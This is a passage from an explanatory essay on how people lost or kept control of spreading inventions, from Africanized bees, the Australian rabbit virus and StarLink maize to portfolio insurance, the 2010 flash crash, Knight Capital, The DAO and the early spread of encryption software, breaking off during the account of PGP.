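Suppose that *N*₀ organisms escape and that each leaves, on average, *R* successors in the next period, which might be a few days for a virus or a year for a bee colony. After *t* periods their number is

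*N*ₜ = *N*₀ × *R*ᵗ

If *R* is below 1 the population dwindles, and if it is above 1 the population grows. For 100 escaped organisms, the formula gives these numbers:

| Periods | *R* = 0.5 | *R* = 0.9 | *R* = 1.1 | *R* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 59 | 161 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 0 | 35 | 259 | 102,400 |
| 20 | 0 | 12 | 673 | 105 million |

When *R* is well above 1, the starting number hardly matters. If *R* is 2 and the staff catch 99 of 100 escapees, the descendants of the last one will number 100 in under seven periods. A single lapse can therefore undo ten years of successful containment at a laboratory. By contrast, a company that recalls 10,000 faulty kettles and gets back 9,900 has solved 99% of the problem, because the other 100 can't reproduce.

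People can push *R* down by killing or isolating what escaped. If each organism would otherwise leave *g* successors, and people remove a share *c* of the population in every period, then *R* = *g*(1 − *c*). *R* is below 1 only if *c* is greater than 1 − 1/*g*. To shrink a population that doubles each period, people must remove more than half of it each period, and for one that grows tenfold they must remove more than 90%. They also have to keep removing organisms, because a doubling population recovers from a single 90% cull in little more than three periods.

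The formula describes averages, so a few escaped organisms may die out by chance even when *R* is above 1. Any real population also eventually runs short of food or hosts. *R* depends on the surroundings as much as on the organism. The same arithmetic applies to computer programs that copy themselves.

### African bees in Brazil

In the 1950s the Brazilian government asked Warwick Kerr, a geneticist, for a bee that would make more honey in the tropics. According to *Engaging indigenous and academic knowledge on bees in the Amazon*, Kerr brought 36 queens from southern Africa to a research station in the state of São Paulo in 1956 and crossed them with European bees. He kept the surviving stock in hives fitted with queen excluders, grids that let worker bees through but hold back the larger queen. In October 1957 a local beekeeper noticed the grids and took them off. The plan had no second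 barrier, and 26 queens left with small swarms.

The escaped bees interbred with the European honeybees already in Brazil. *Clinical complications in envenoming by Apis honeybee stings* attributes the hybrids' success partly to their reproducing faster, swarming more often and being less selective about nesting sites. A honeybee colony reproduces by swarming, so these traits raise *R* directly. The hybrids reached southern Mexico in 1986. The research station is about 6,400 kilometres in a straight line from Mexico's southern border, so they advanced by more than 200 kilometres a year. *Reexamination of honey bee Africanization in Mexico and other regions* gives their present range as northern Argentina to the central and southern United States.

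The hybrid bees defend their nests far more fiercely than European bees do. *Massive envenomations by bees in French Guiana* notes that Venezuela reported over 400 deaths in 15 years, and that every honeybee population in South America is now a hybrid to some degree. Nobody recovered the escaped bees, and they no longer exist as a separate population. Beekeepers adapted to the hybrids instead and gained an unplanned benefit. The hybrids survive infestation by *Varroa*, a parasitic mite, without treatment, according to *Natural selection, selective breeding, and the evolution of resistance of honeybees*. Kerr had set out to produce a bee that would thrive in the tropics, and in a sense he succeeded, but he could not control where it spread or how it behaved there.

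### The rabbit virus on Wardang Island

Australia had already lost control of its rabbits. Thomas Austin introduced them in 1859 for hunting, and by 1995 there were about 300 million, according to CSIRO, the national science agency. In March 1995 its scientists opened a quarantine station on Wardang Island, off South Australia, to test a virus that kills rabbits. They intended to release it in 1998. Until then, they relied on quarantine pens and three kilometres of sea to contain it. The authorities had also prepared a plan, Operation Garter, in case it reached the mainland.

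*Rabbit haemorrhagic disease* reconstructs the outbreak from maps and other records. On 23 September the virus spread from one pen to another, and it probably infected a rabbit outside the quarantine area the next day. Staff found infected rabbits there on 29 September. The emergency plan worked on the island. Staff poisoned the island's rabbits, fumigated the burrows and tore them up, and the last active case there was on 19 October, according to Meat & Livestock Australia, an industry body.

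But the virus had probably reached the mainland around 1 October, eleven days before anyone found a dead rabbit there. It also reached two places more than 300 kilometres away by 22 October, and possibly by the 12th or 13th. Insects most likely carried it. Operation Garter failed, according to *Australia’s War against Rabbits* (Effler, 2015), a review of Brian Cooke's history of the episode. The virus was in Queensland by December. *The impact of rabbit haemorrhagic disease on wild rabbit (Oryctolagus cuniculus) populations* (Story, Berman and colleagues, 2004) found that it crossed the state at a rate of at least 91 kilometres a month, about five times the average pace of the bees.

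The virus worked as the scientists wanted. At one site in the Flinders Ranges, it reduced the number of rabbits by 95% in November 1995, according to *The initial impact of rabbit hemorrhagic disease on European rabbit populations* (1998). But the scientists and the government lost the choice of when and where to release it, and the chance to finish their planned tests. In 1996 the government approved the virus for pest control and began spreading it deliberately.

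In New Zealand, someone released the virus illegally in 1997. Effler reports that farmers, who wanted fewer rabbits, helped it spread while the government was trying to stop it. A technology that can reproduce is even harder to contain when some people want it to spread.

### StarLink maize

StarLink was a maize variety with an added gene for a protein that kills insect pests. Aventis CropScience sold it in the United States from 1998. The protein broke down slowly in digestion, as some food allergens do, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed the maize only in animal feed and industrial products. To keep it out of food, Aventis was supposed to have farmers sign agreements about where they would sell the grain and make sure they left about 200 metres between StarLink and other maize.

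These precautions required a lot from people who had little reason to care about them. Some farmers later said that nobody had told them about the restrictions. Grain stores routinely mixed maize from many farms, and the wind carried pollen into neighbouring fields. In September 2000 a coalition of environmental groups announced that tests had found StarLink in taco shells, and food companies eventually recalled about 300 products. StarLink had been grown on less than half a per cent of the country's maize land. Japan and South Korea found it in American imports and cut their purchases.

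This time, people got nearly all of it back. Aventis gave up its licence within weeks, and the company and the government arranged to buy the harvest. Seed companies found the protein in seed of other varieties, so the government bought contaminated seed too, and mills tested incoming grain for years. In 2007 the EPA concluded that the protein had almost vanished from the food supply. Government doctors who examined people reporting allergic reactions found no evidence that StarLink had caused them.

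Maize barely survives without farmers, and most American growers buy new hybrid seed every year. Once companies stopped selling StarLink maize and screened their seed for it, its *R* fell well below 1, but the clean-up still took about seven years.

### Why some outbreaks stopped

A type of influenza that had disappeared in 1957 returned in 1977, first in China and the Soviet Union, and spread around the world within a year. It closely matched strains from about 1950. A virus that had kept circulating since then would have changed much more, so most researchers suspect that this one had been stored in a freezer. One theory is that it escaped in a laboratory accident, but Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall argued in 2015 that a vaccine trial gone wrong was more plausible. Nobody contained it, and its descendants circulated until another influenza virus displaced them in 2009.

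In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, caught smallpox and died. She worked above a smallpox laboratory, though investigators never firmly established how the virus had reached her. Health officials traced, vaccinated and quarantined her contacts. Only her mother fell ill, and she recovered.

The following year, anthrax from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. Anthrax almost never passes from one person to another, so the deaths ended without any need to trace a chain of infection.

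In 2004, officials in Beijing had to trace an outbreak of SARS, a respiratory disease that had caused an international epidemic the year before, after researchers at a virology institute caught it. The disease infected nine people and killed one. Health workers quarantined hundreds of others, and the outbreak ended within weeks.

People with smallpox or SARS mostly spread the disease after they are visibly ill, so officials can find them in time. Many people with influenza are infectious before they feel sick, or never feel sick enough to see a doctor. The success at Birmingham therefore shows that vaccination and contact tracing can contain smallpox, but it is weak evidence about what would have worked against the 1977 influenza virus. Famous accidents are also a biased sample, because an infection that stops with one laboratory worker seldom makes the news.

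People can sometimes reverse a spread that has gone on for decades. *Exploring Host–Pathogen Interactions through Biological Control* describes how cats were brought to Marion Island, in the southern Indian Ocean, in 1949 to catch mice and had multiplied to over 2,000 by 1975. In 1977 the authorities introduced a cat virus, which cut the population to about 600 within five years. Trappers and hunters killed the rest, and the island has had no cats since 1991. It helped that the island is small and remote and that no new cats could arrive, but nobody has managed anything similar with Brazil's bees.

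### The recombinant DNA pause

Since recovery is so uncertain, scientists have sometimes tried to agree on precautions before anything escapes. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that altered bacteria might cause cancer in people. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had planned such an experiment himself, asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments. According to Vermeer, Berg later wrote that university and industrial laboratories universally observed the pause. Berg had an easier task than Szilard in 1939 because the people asking for restraint led their field and asked only for a delay.

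The pause ended in February 1975 with a meeting at Asilomar, in California. About 140 people attended, mostly scientists, with some lawyers, journalists and officials. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that grew stricter as the estimated danger rose. The precautions included physical barriers and weakened microbes that would be unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. Weakening the microbes amounts to setting *R* below 1 in advance, so that an escape dies out even if nobody notices it.

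In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms failed to appear. The precautions deserve only part of the credit for the safe record since then, because scientists went on to do a great deal of the same work under much looser rules without disaster. The original danger was probably smaller than Berg's committee feared. Asilomar does show that competing researchers will stop work for several months if they trust the people asking and expect to start again.

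Critics have mostly objected that the organisers left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the meeting's agenda. Five Soviet scientists attended and joined the consensus while their government was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, and the leak at Sverdlovsk came four years later. Others objected that the scientists were regulating themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that they were making public policy in private, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary halt on some of the research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The federal rules also did not cover companies that took no federal money, although many chose to comply.

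### He Jiankui's edited babies

By 2013, researchers had a precise gene-editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, which renewed discussion of editing human genes. Editing an embryo changes DNA that the resulting person can pass on to their children. Scientists soon called for a moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos until there was agreement on how to do so safely and ethically. In November 2018, He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV.

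His work broke Chinese regulations, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. Vermeer treats the case as a failure of governance, particularly because other researchers knew about the work and did not stop it. It is also an example of the unilateralist's curse, since one man who disagreed with the others could go ahead on his own.

China's courts responded more firmly than scientists did. Some scientists called for a global moratorium on all clinical use, but many leading researchers thought this unnecessary and unhelpful. Later reports from the American National Academies and the World Health Organization (WHO) set out how governments should oversee such work, including criteria for trials, but did not strictly recommend a moratorium. China amended its criminal law, from 2021, to punish implanting edited embryos. The breach was serious for the children involved but never threatened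 to get out of control, because the edits could spread only through their descendants, over generations. That leaves far more time to respond than a virus does.

### The call not to build mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and use mainly right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that evolution could not produce one from existing life in small steps.

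In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and might miss mirror bacteria altogether. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might miss them too, so *c* in the growth formula could be close to zero. However, mirror bacteria would find fewer nutrients they could use, which would lower *g*. Nobody can measure *R* for a mirror bacterium without first making one, and *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times commentary by researchers at the National University of Singapore, acknowledges that many of the risks are extrapolations.

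Some of the people behind the warning were giving up their own research goal. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that they included recipients of a three-million-dollar American government grant awarded in 2019 to work towards it. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the co-authors do not believe anyone is now actively trying to create mirror bacteria. However, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) notes that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell, and that others might try because they doubt the danger or think they could control it. In February 2026, WHO estimated that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away.

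Governments have begun to act, so far mostly through funding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as a first step towards stronger government measures. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board called the risks extraordinarily high and recommended a global forum on governance. UNESCO's bioethics committee has supported a moratorium.

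*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but no binding global ban exists. The policy does not restrict purely computational work unless a foreign entity of concern is involved, and it acknowledges that stopping privately funded research would need further legislation. Agencies plan to begin applying it in mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad categories, which cover much more than mirror life, will hamper work on infectious disease.

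Supporters of a ban also disagree about how early researchers should have to stop work that could lead to a mirror organism. Mirror molecules are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, and some of the techniques for making them would also help someone build a mirror cell. The Singapore researchers suggest increasing scrutiny as the work gets closer to something that can reproduce. Researchers would lose little by giving up the organism itself, since WHO sees few benefits that chemists couldn't get in other ways. That makes restraint easier for mirror life than it was for recombinant DNA, and nobody with both the ability to build such an organism and a strong wish to do so has yet tested the agreement.

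Kalra and colleagues think it would be a mistake to wait for warning signs, because the first successful experiment might also make containment impossible. They advise the United States to be open about its work, engage China early, and promise not to build mirror life even if it suspects someone else is trying to. Szilard and Einstein gave Roosevelt nearly the opposite advice in 1939, when they feared a German bomb. The cases differ because a country could hope to deter a rival's bomb by having its own, while a second mirror organism would offer no protection against the first.

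## How did the makers of financial instruments lose control of them?

Inventors of financial instruments seldom keep them to themselves for long. When a firm makes money from a new contract or trading rule, its competitors can usually work out how to offer something similar, and the firm can rarely stop them. The more serious losses of control have come later, when many firms used an invention at once, or when a firm's software traded faster than its staff could follow.

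### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

Hayne Leland, a finance professor at Berkeley, thought of portfolio insurance during a sleepless night in September 1976, according to the South China Morning Post. He developed it with his colleague Mark Rubinstein (Université Paris-Dauphine, 2015), and in 1980 they founded a firm with John O'Brien to sell it to pension funds and other large investors.

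*Alternative Paths to Portfolio Insurance* (Rubinstein, 1985) describes ideal portfolio insurance as a portfolio plus an insurance policy that guarantees it against loss until a set date. An investor can get this by buying a put option, the right to sell at a fixed price, but in the early 1980s it was hard to buy puts large enough for a pension fund. Leland realised that a fund could imitate a put by moving money between shares and cash. The fund buys shares as prices rise and sells them as prices fall, so by the time the market reaches its chosen floor, it holds only cash and can't lose any more.

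The rule assumes that the fund can always find a buyer near the last price. That is reasonable for one fund, but less so if many funds sell at once. After the crash, President Ronald Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, led by the banker Nicholas Brady. The task force (1988) found that a typical model called for selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall.

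Suppose that every billion dollars of sales pushes the market down by 0.5% (an invented figure), and that bad news takes 3% off prices. If funds with $60 billion in shares follow the rule, they sell 6% of their holdings, or $3.6 billion. This lowers prices by another 1.8%, so they sell another $2.2 billion, which lowers prices by another 1.1%, and so on. If each 1% fall sets off enough selling to cause a further fall of *b*%, the total fall is

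3% × (1 + *b* + *b*² + …) = 3% ÷ (1 − *b*)

| Shares held under the rule | *b* | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.01 | 3.03% |
| $10 billion | 0.1 | 3.3% |
| $60 billion | 0.6 | 7.5% |
| $90 billion | 0.9 | 30% |

The number *b* behaves like *R* for an escaped virus. At $100 billion, *b* reaches 1 and nothing in the formula stops the fall. Real markets also contain bargain hunters, who buy when prices drop, and speculators, who may sell early because they know what the funds will have to do next.

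The commission estimated that portfolio insurance covered between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares in October 1987, more than four times the amount at the start of the year. It also thought the product had helped to push prices up beforehand, because pension funds believed they could sell quickly and so bought more shares.

On Wednesday 14 October, the government announced a larger trade deficit than investors expected, and members of a congressional committee proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers. By Friday evening the market had fallen by about 10%. Under their models, the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion by then, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares. Other traders could see that the insurers were behind, and some sold first in the hope of buying back more cheaply.

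On Monday the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by 22.6%, which is still its worst day. The insurers mostly sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows the whole market. These sales were equivalent to $4 billion of shares and made up over 40% of futures trading, excluding trades by the exchange's market makers. Three of the insurers also sold almost $2 billion of shares. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms noted that even this was a small fraction of what the insurers' formulas required. It blamed an "illusion of liquidity", meaning that the insurers had wrongly assumed that a market able to absorb ordinary sales could also absorb theirs.

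Tuesday was more dangerous. Clearinghouses, which collect money from traders who have lost and pay those who have won, fell behind. Two investment banks waited until mid-afternoon for $1.5 billion, amid false rumours that the futures clearinghouse was failing. Around midday the Chicago Mercantile Exchange suspended futures trading. The Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes, then lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures trading resumed. Before the market opened, the Federal Reserve had promised to supply cash to the financial system, and the commission believed that far worse could have happened without that promise.

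Leland told the South China Morning Post that he went from "somewhat of a hero to somewhat of a goat". He had a partial defence, because portfolio insurance explains the speed of the fall better than its size. The economist Richard Roll pointed out in 1988 that markets had crashed around the world, including in countries with hardly any portfolio insurance, and that most had fallen further than the American one. The Dow also settled at 1,900 to 2,000 in late 1987, more than a fifth below its level before the crash, which suggests that investors had come to think the old prices were too high.

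Every fund that used the rule could have stopped. One sold 13 batches of shares on Monday, each worth almost $100 million, and stopped at about two o'clock. But no single fund controlled the combined effect of all the sales, and neither did Leland's firm, which had no power over the competitors that had copied its product.

### J.P. Morgan and credit derivatives

In the 1990s, a team at the bank J.P. Morgan helped create a market in *credit default swaps*. The buyer of a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if a particular borrower defaults. A bank that buys a swap can therefore keep a loan on its books, and its relationship with the customer, while the seller takes on the risk.

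In December 1997 the team applied this to a collection of loans in a deal called BISTRO. J.P. Morgan had $9.7 billion of credit exposure to about 300 companies. A company created for the deal sold $700 million of notes to investors, who would bear the losses if some of those companies defaulted. J.P. Morgan would lose money only if losses exceeded roughly 7% of the total, which seemed very unlikely. Bankers called the remaining risk, roughly $9 billion, "super-senior", meaning safer than the safest ordinary investment. To satisfy its regulators, J.P. Morgan later paid the insurer AIG a tiny fee to take on much of this risk.

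Other banks soon copied the deal, and several wanted to use it for mortgages. Gillian Tett, a journalist who interviewed the team for *Fool's Gold* (2009), found that the team had tried this too and was uneasy about it. The team had long records of corporate defaults, but little information about how many American homeowners might default at the same time.

A small calculation shows why they were right to worry. Suppose an investor in a pool of 100 mortgages loses money only if more than 15 default, and each mortgage has a 5% chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the investor's chance of losing money is below one in 10,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a housing slump. Each mortgage has a 32% chance of default in a slump and a 2% chance otherwise. The overall chance of default for each mortgage is still 5%, but the investor's chance of losing money is now about one in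 ten.

J.P. Morgan largely stayed out of this business, but its competitors bundled risky mortgages into securities, then bundled the riskier parts of those securities again. They also used credit default swaps to create bundles of bets on mortgages, which contained no mortgages themselves. The face value of all credit default swaps rose from under $1 trillion in 2001 to about $60 trillion at the end of 2007. These figures overstate the danger, since many of the contracts cancelled each other out, but they show roughly how quickly the market grew.

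House prices then fell across the country. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS had kept large super-senior holdings tied to mortgages, and lost tens of billions of dollars. AIG had sold protection on nearly $80 billion of similar holdings. Its contracts required it to hand over collateral as the holdings' market value fell, even before many of them defaulted, and in September 2008 it ran out of cash. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion, and the government's commitments eventually reached about $180 billion.

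The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that such derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis, while three dissenting members gave more weight to a worldwide credit bubble. Banks could have made bad mortgage loans without BISTRO, but credit derivatives let them and their customers bet on the same loans many times over and made it harder to know who would bear the losses.

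J.P. Morgan, by then JPMorgan Chase, controlled its own positions well enough to buy a failing rival, Bear Stearns, in March 2008, with help from the Federal Reserve. But its inventors had no say over what AIG or Citigroup did with their idea. The bank's own caution didn't last, and in 2012 its traders in London lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

By 2010, computers did much of the trading that people had done in 1987. On 6 May that year, the Dow fell almost 1,000 points, most of it within minutes, then recovered to close 348 points down, as MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported. Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the afternoon's events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

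Markets were already nervous about Greece's debts. At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 stock index futures, according to the passage quoted by Mother Jones (2010). The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. CNNMoney (2010) noted that the press widely identified the investor as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager. The firm replied that perhaps 250 other investors had traded the same contract that day and that it had not meant to disrupt anything.

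Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within seconds. When they could not find other buyers, they sold to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the staff's finding that these firms traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, which the selling program used as a measure of how much more the market could absorb. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If the traders then passed contracts back and forth until the volume reached 30,000, it would try to sell 2,700, even though nobody new wanted to buy.

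At 2:45 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused futures trading for five seconds. CME Group, which owns the exchange, says that futures stopped falling at that moment while the stock market, which had no such mechanism, kept dropping. CME Group has an interest in this account, but SEC (2010) slides from a joint meeting with the CFTC also show the rebound starting at the pause. Some shares in well-known companies briefly sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

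*Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, said there was "no one culprit". *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011) found that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. A later version by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues reported that the most active of these traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with misleading others by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty, but economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

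As far as anyone has shown, the main programs worked as their owners intended. The selling program sold, and the high-frequency traders avoided holding contracts for long. The owners had operational control of their own programs, but only the exchanges could stop the whole market.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost control of its software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident to 2003, when Knight stopped using code called Power Peg but left it on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In 2005 programmers moved the part that signalled when Power Peg had bought or sold enough, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

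In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a programme at the New York Stock Exchange and reused the software switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code onto seven of the eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked. On 1 August, starting an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

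When trading began at 9:30, the eighth server reactivated Power Peg, which kept sending orders even after the customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into over four million trades in 45 minutes. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block an order. While looking for the cause, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and Power Peg started running on those as well.

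Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses nearly bankrupted the firm. A group of investors rescued it within days in return for most of its shares, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

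Knight's engineers could have disconnected the system, but they had no instructions about when to do so. The SEC found that a simple second check could have prevented the accident. Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without asking which other systems might send bad orders.

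Since 2011, the SEC's market access rule had required brokers to have automatic limits that stop bad orders before they reach an exchange. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the system that failed. Its compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that the case against Knight was the first the SEC brought under the rule.

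### The DAO

The developers of The DAO deliberately built it without a stop button like the one Knight used too late. The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a network of computers that keep a shared ledger of who owns its currency, ether. Nobody can alter such a program, called a smart contract, after it is posted unless its code allows it. Investors bought tokens with ether and voted on how to spend the money. By the end of May 2016 the fund had raised about $150 million.

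Slock.it, the German company that wrote most of the code, could not change the program or halt it. Investors could vote to move to a new version, but a vote took two weeks. Under the fund's terms, the code took precedence over any description of it. In late May three researchers called for a moratorium because of flaws in the voting rules. On 12 June, after programmers had found a different kind of flaw in similar contracts, one of Slock.it's founders assured investors that no money was at risk.

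Five days later an attacker began taking The DAO's ether. When an investor asked to withdraw ether, The DAO's program sent the payment before updating its record of the investor's balance. The attacker had written a program that responded to each payment by immediately requesting another. Because the recorded balance had not yet changed, The DAO's program paid again. By repeating this, the attacker removed 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million.

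However, The DAO's code kept the stolen ether in a separate fund, where nobody could spend it for about a month. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether somewhere safer, while the Ethereum community argued about what to do. Ethereum's developers first proposed freezing the stolen funds, but dropped the idea when researchers found that it would expose the network to attack. On 20 July most of the network switched to software that rewrote the ledger, moving the ether to a new contract from which investors could reclaim it.

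Opponents of the change argued that the attacker had only done what the code permitted, and that a ledger a majority could rewrite gave little protection against later majorities. In an informal poll, 87% of the votes supported the change, but the holders who took part owned only about a twentieth of all ether. A minority kept running the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still had the money. Slock.it never regained control, and the recovery depended on thousands of people who ran the network and on a delay that gave them time to agree.

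### What restored control

The best-known remedy is the *circuit breaker*, an automatic halt in trading when prices move too far. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms recommended coordinated halts across the markets for shares, futures and options. These halts would give traders time to settle their debts, and would give potential buyers who do not trade by formula time to decide what shares are worth. American exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988. On 6 May 2010 prices did not fall far enough to trigger them, so regulators added limits for individual shares.

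Trading halts can't make shares worth more. The American circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, and prices kept falling until later that month. A badly designed circuit breaker can make a fall worse, because investors may rush to sell before trading stops. China introduced one in January 2016 and abandoned it after it ended trading early on two days in the first week.

Central clearing addresses losses that build up slowly. A clearinghouse stands between the two sides of a contract and collects collateral from both as prices change. In 2009 the G20 leaders agreed that standard derivatives should be cleared this way. If AIG had been required to post collateral from the start, it would probably have sold much less protection. But its contracts were custom-made, and a clearinghouse might have refused them. Clearing also concentrates risk in the clearinghouse, and its failure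 would do more damage than the failure of most banks, as the rumours of October 1987 suggested.

The state can act when everything else has failed, because it can lend more than any private firm can. The American government eventually recovered more from AIG than it had put in, but it took an enormous risk with taxpayers' money. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms had warned in 1988 that investors might take bigger risks if they expected the Federal Reserve to save them. Authority went to exchanges, clearinghouses and governments rather than back to the inventors.

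### Lost control or misjudged risk?

One useful test for a loss of operational control is whether a stop command, obeyed immediately, would have prevented the harm. At Knight it would have prevented nearly all of it, so Knight clearly lost operational control. This is the only one of these cases in which a firm's own working stop mechanism would have been enough. The loss was also brief, and other people limited the damage by refusing to let Knight fail. A stop command would have helped at The DAO too, but the developers had given up the power to issue one before the attack, and had misjudged how good their code was.

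In 1987 a command to stop selling would have eased the pressure on the market, but any fund that used it would have lost the protection it was paying for. The users misjudged whether their plan could work when everyone followed it. Leland and his partners arguably lost control over how their idea was used, though they had only ever had authority over their own clients. J.P. Morgan's team similarly lost control of credit derivatives around the time other banks copied them.

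AIG's case is harder to classify. It began as a misjudgement, since AIG signed its contracts freely and thought they were almost riskless. Its managers became worried about mortgages and stopped selling most of this protection around the start of 2006. But the contracts they had already signed ran for years, and by 2008 AIG could neither cancel them nor afford to pay somebody else to take them over.

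## Who kept control of software and encryption?

Knight Capital's faulty program ran only on the firm's own servers, but software is much harder to control once somebody else has a copy. A second atomic bomb needs its own plutonium and a second swarm of bees needs its own nest, but a program can be copied for almost nothing. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft for years.

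Published programs, like published model weights, can't be reliably recalled. If 500 people have downloaded a file and the owner has a 99% chance of getting each of them to delete it, the chance that all 500 copies disappear is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Anyone who keeps a copy can make more. If the owner goes to court, a judge can stop a company from selling a stolen program, because companies have addresses and bank accounts, but can do little about a stranger who runs it at home.

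### How encryption got out

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For most of the twentieth century, governments had a near-monopoly on strong encryption, and Vermeer points out that hardly anybody else had a use for it. The sender and receiver also had to agree on a key beforehand, which was practical for an embassy but not for two strangers on a computer network.

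In 1976 two researchers at Stanford, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a method called *public-key cryptography*. Each person has two linked keys and makes one of them public. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the matching private key will unscramble it. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had already worked out the same ideas between 1970 and 1974, and the agency kept them secret until 1997. American academics thought of them independently, much as Joliot-Curie's team in Paris reached the chain reaction without Szilard's secret patent.

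The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, worried that it would no longer be able to read foreign messages. By Vermeer's account, it first tried to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research. Then it warned a professional society that a cryptography conference would break arms export rules. The press found out, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA tried discussing the problem with universities instead, and academics accepted a limited security review of their research. This agreement resembled Breit's committee of 1940, but without a war to sustain it, it broke down as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption too.

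The government's stronger weapon was export law. It classed encryption as a munition, and for much of the 1990s companies could easily export only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper may have to try. At a billion keys a second, trying all of them would take this long:

| Key length | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| 40 bits | 18 minutes |
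| 56 bits | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 585 years |
| 128 bits | about 10 billion trillion years |

Machines were soon able to test more than a billion keys a second. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigned against the controls, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

### PGP and the Clipper chip

Philip Zimmermann, a software consultant in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let anyone encrypt email with public-key methods. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) recalls sending it to a couple of friends to distribute in June 1991. It was on the internet the next day. Zimmermann has also said he rushed to finish because a passage in a Senate bill suggested to him that publishing such software would become illegal.

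Jim Bidzos, whose company controlled patents on the encryption method PGP used, pressed universities and online services to take the program down. *Cypher Wars*, a 1994 Wired article, reports that PGP was already impossible to contain. Bidzos had more success with businesses, which kept paying his company for licences until its main patent expired in 2000, even though anyone could read about the method in a textbook.

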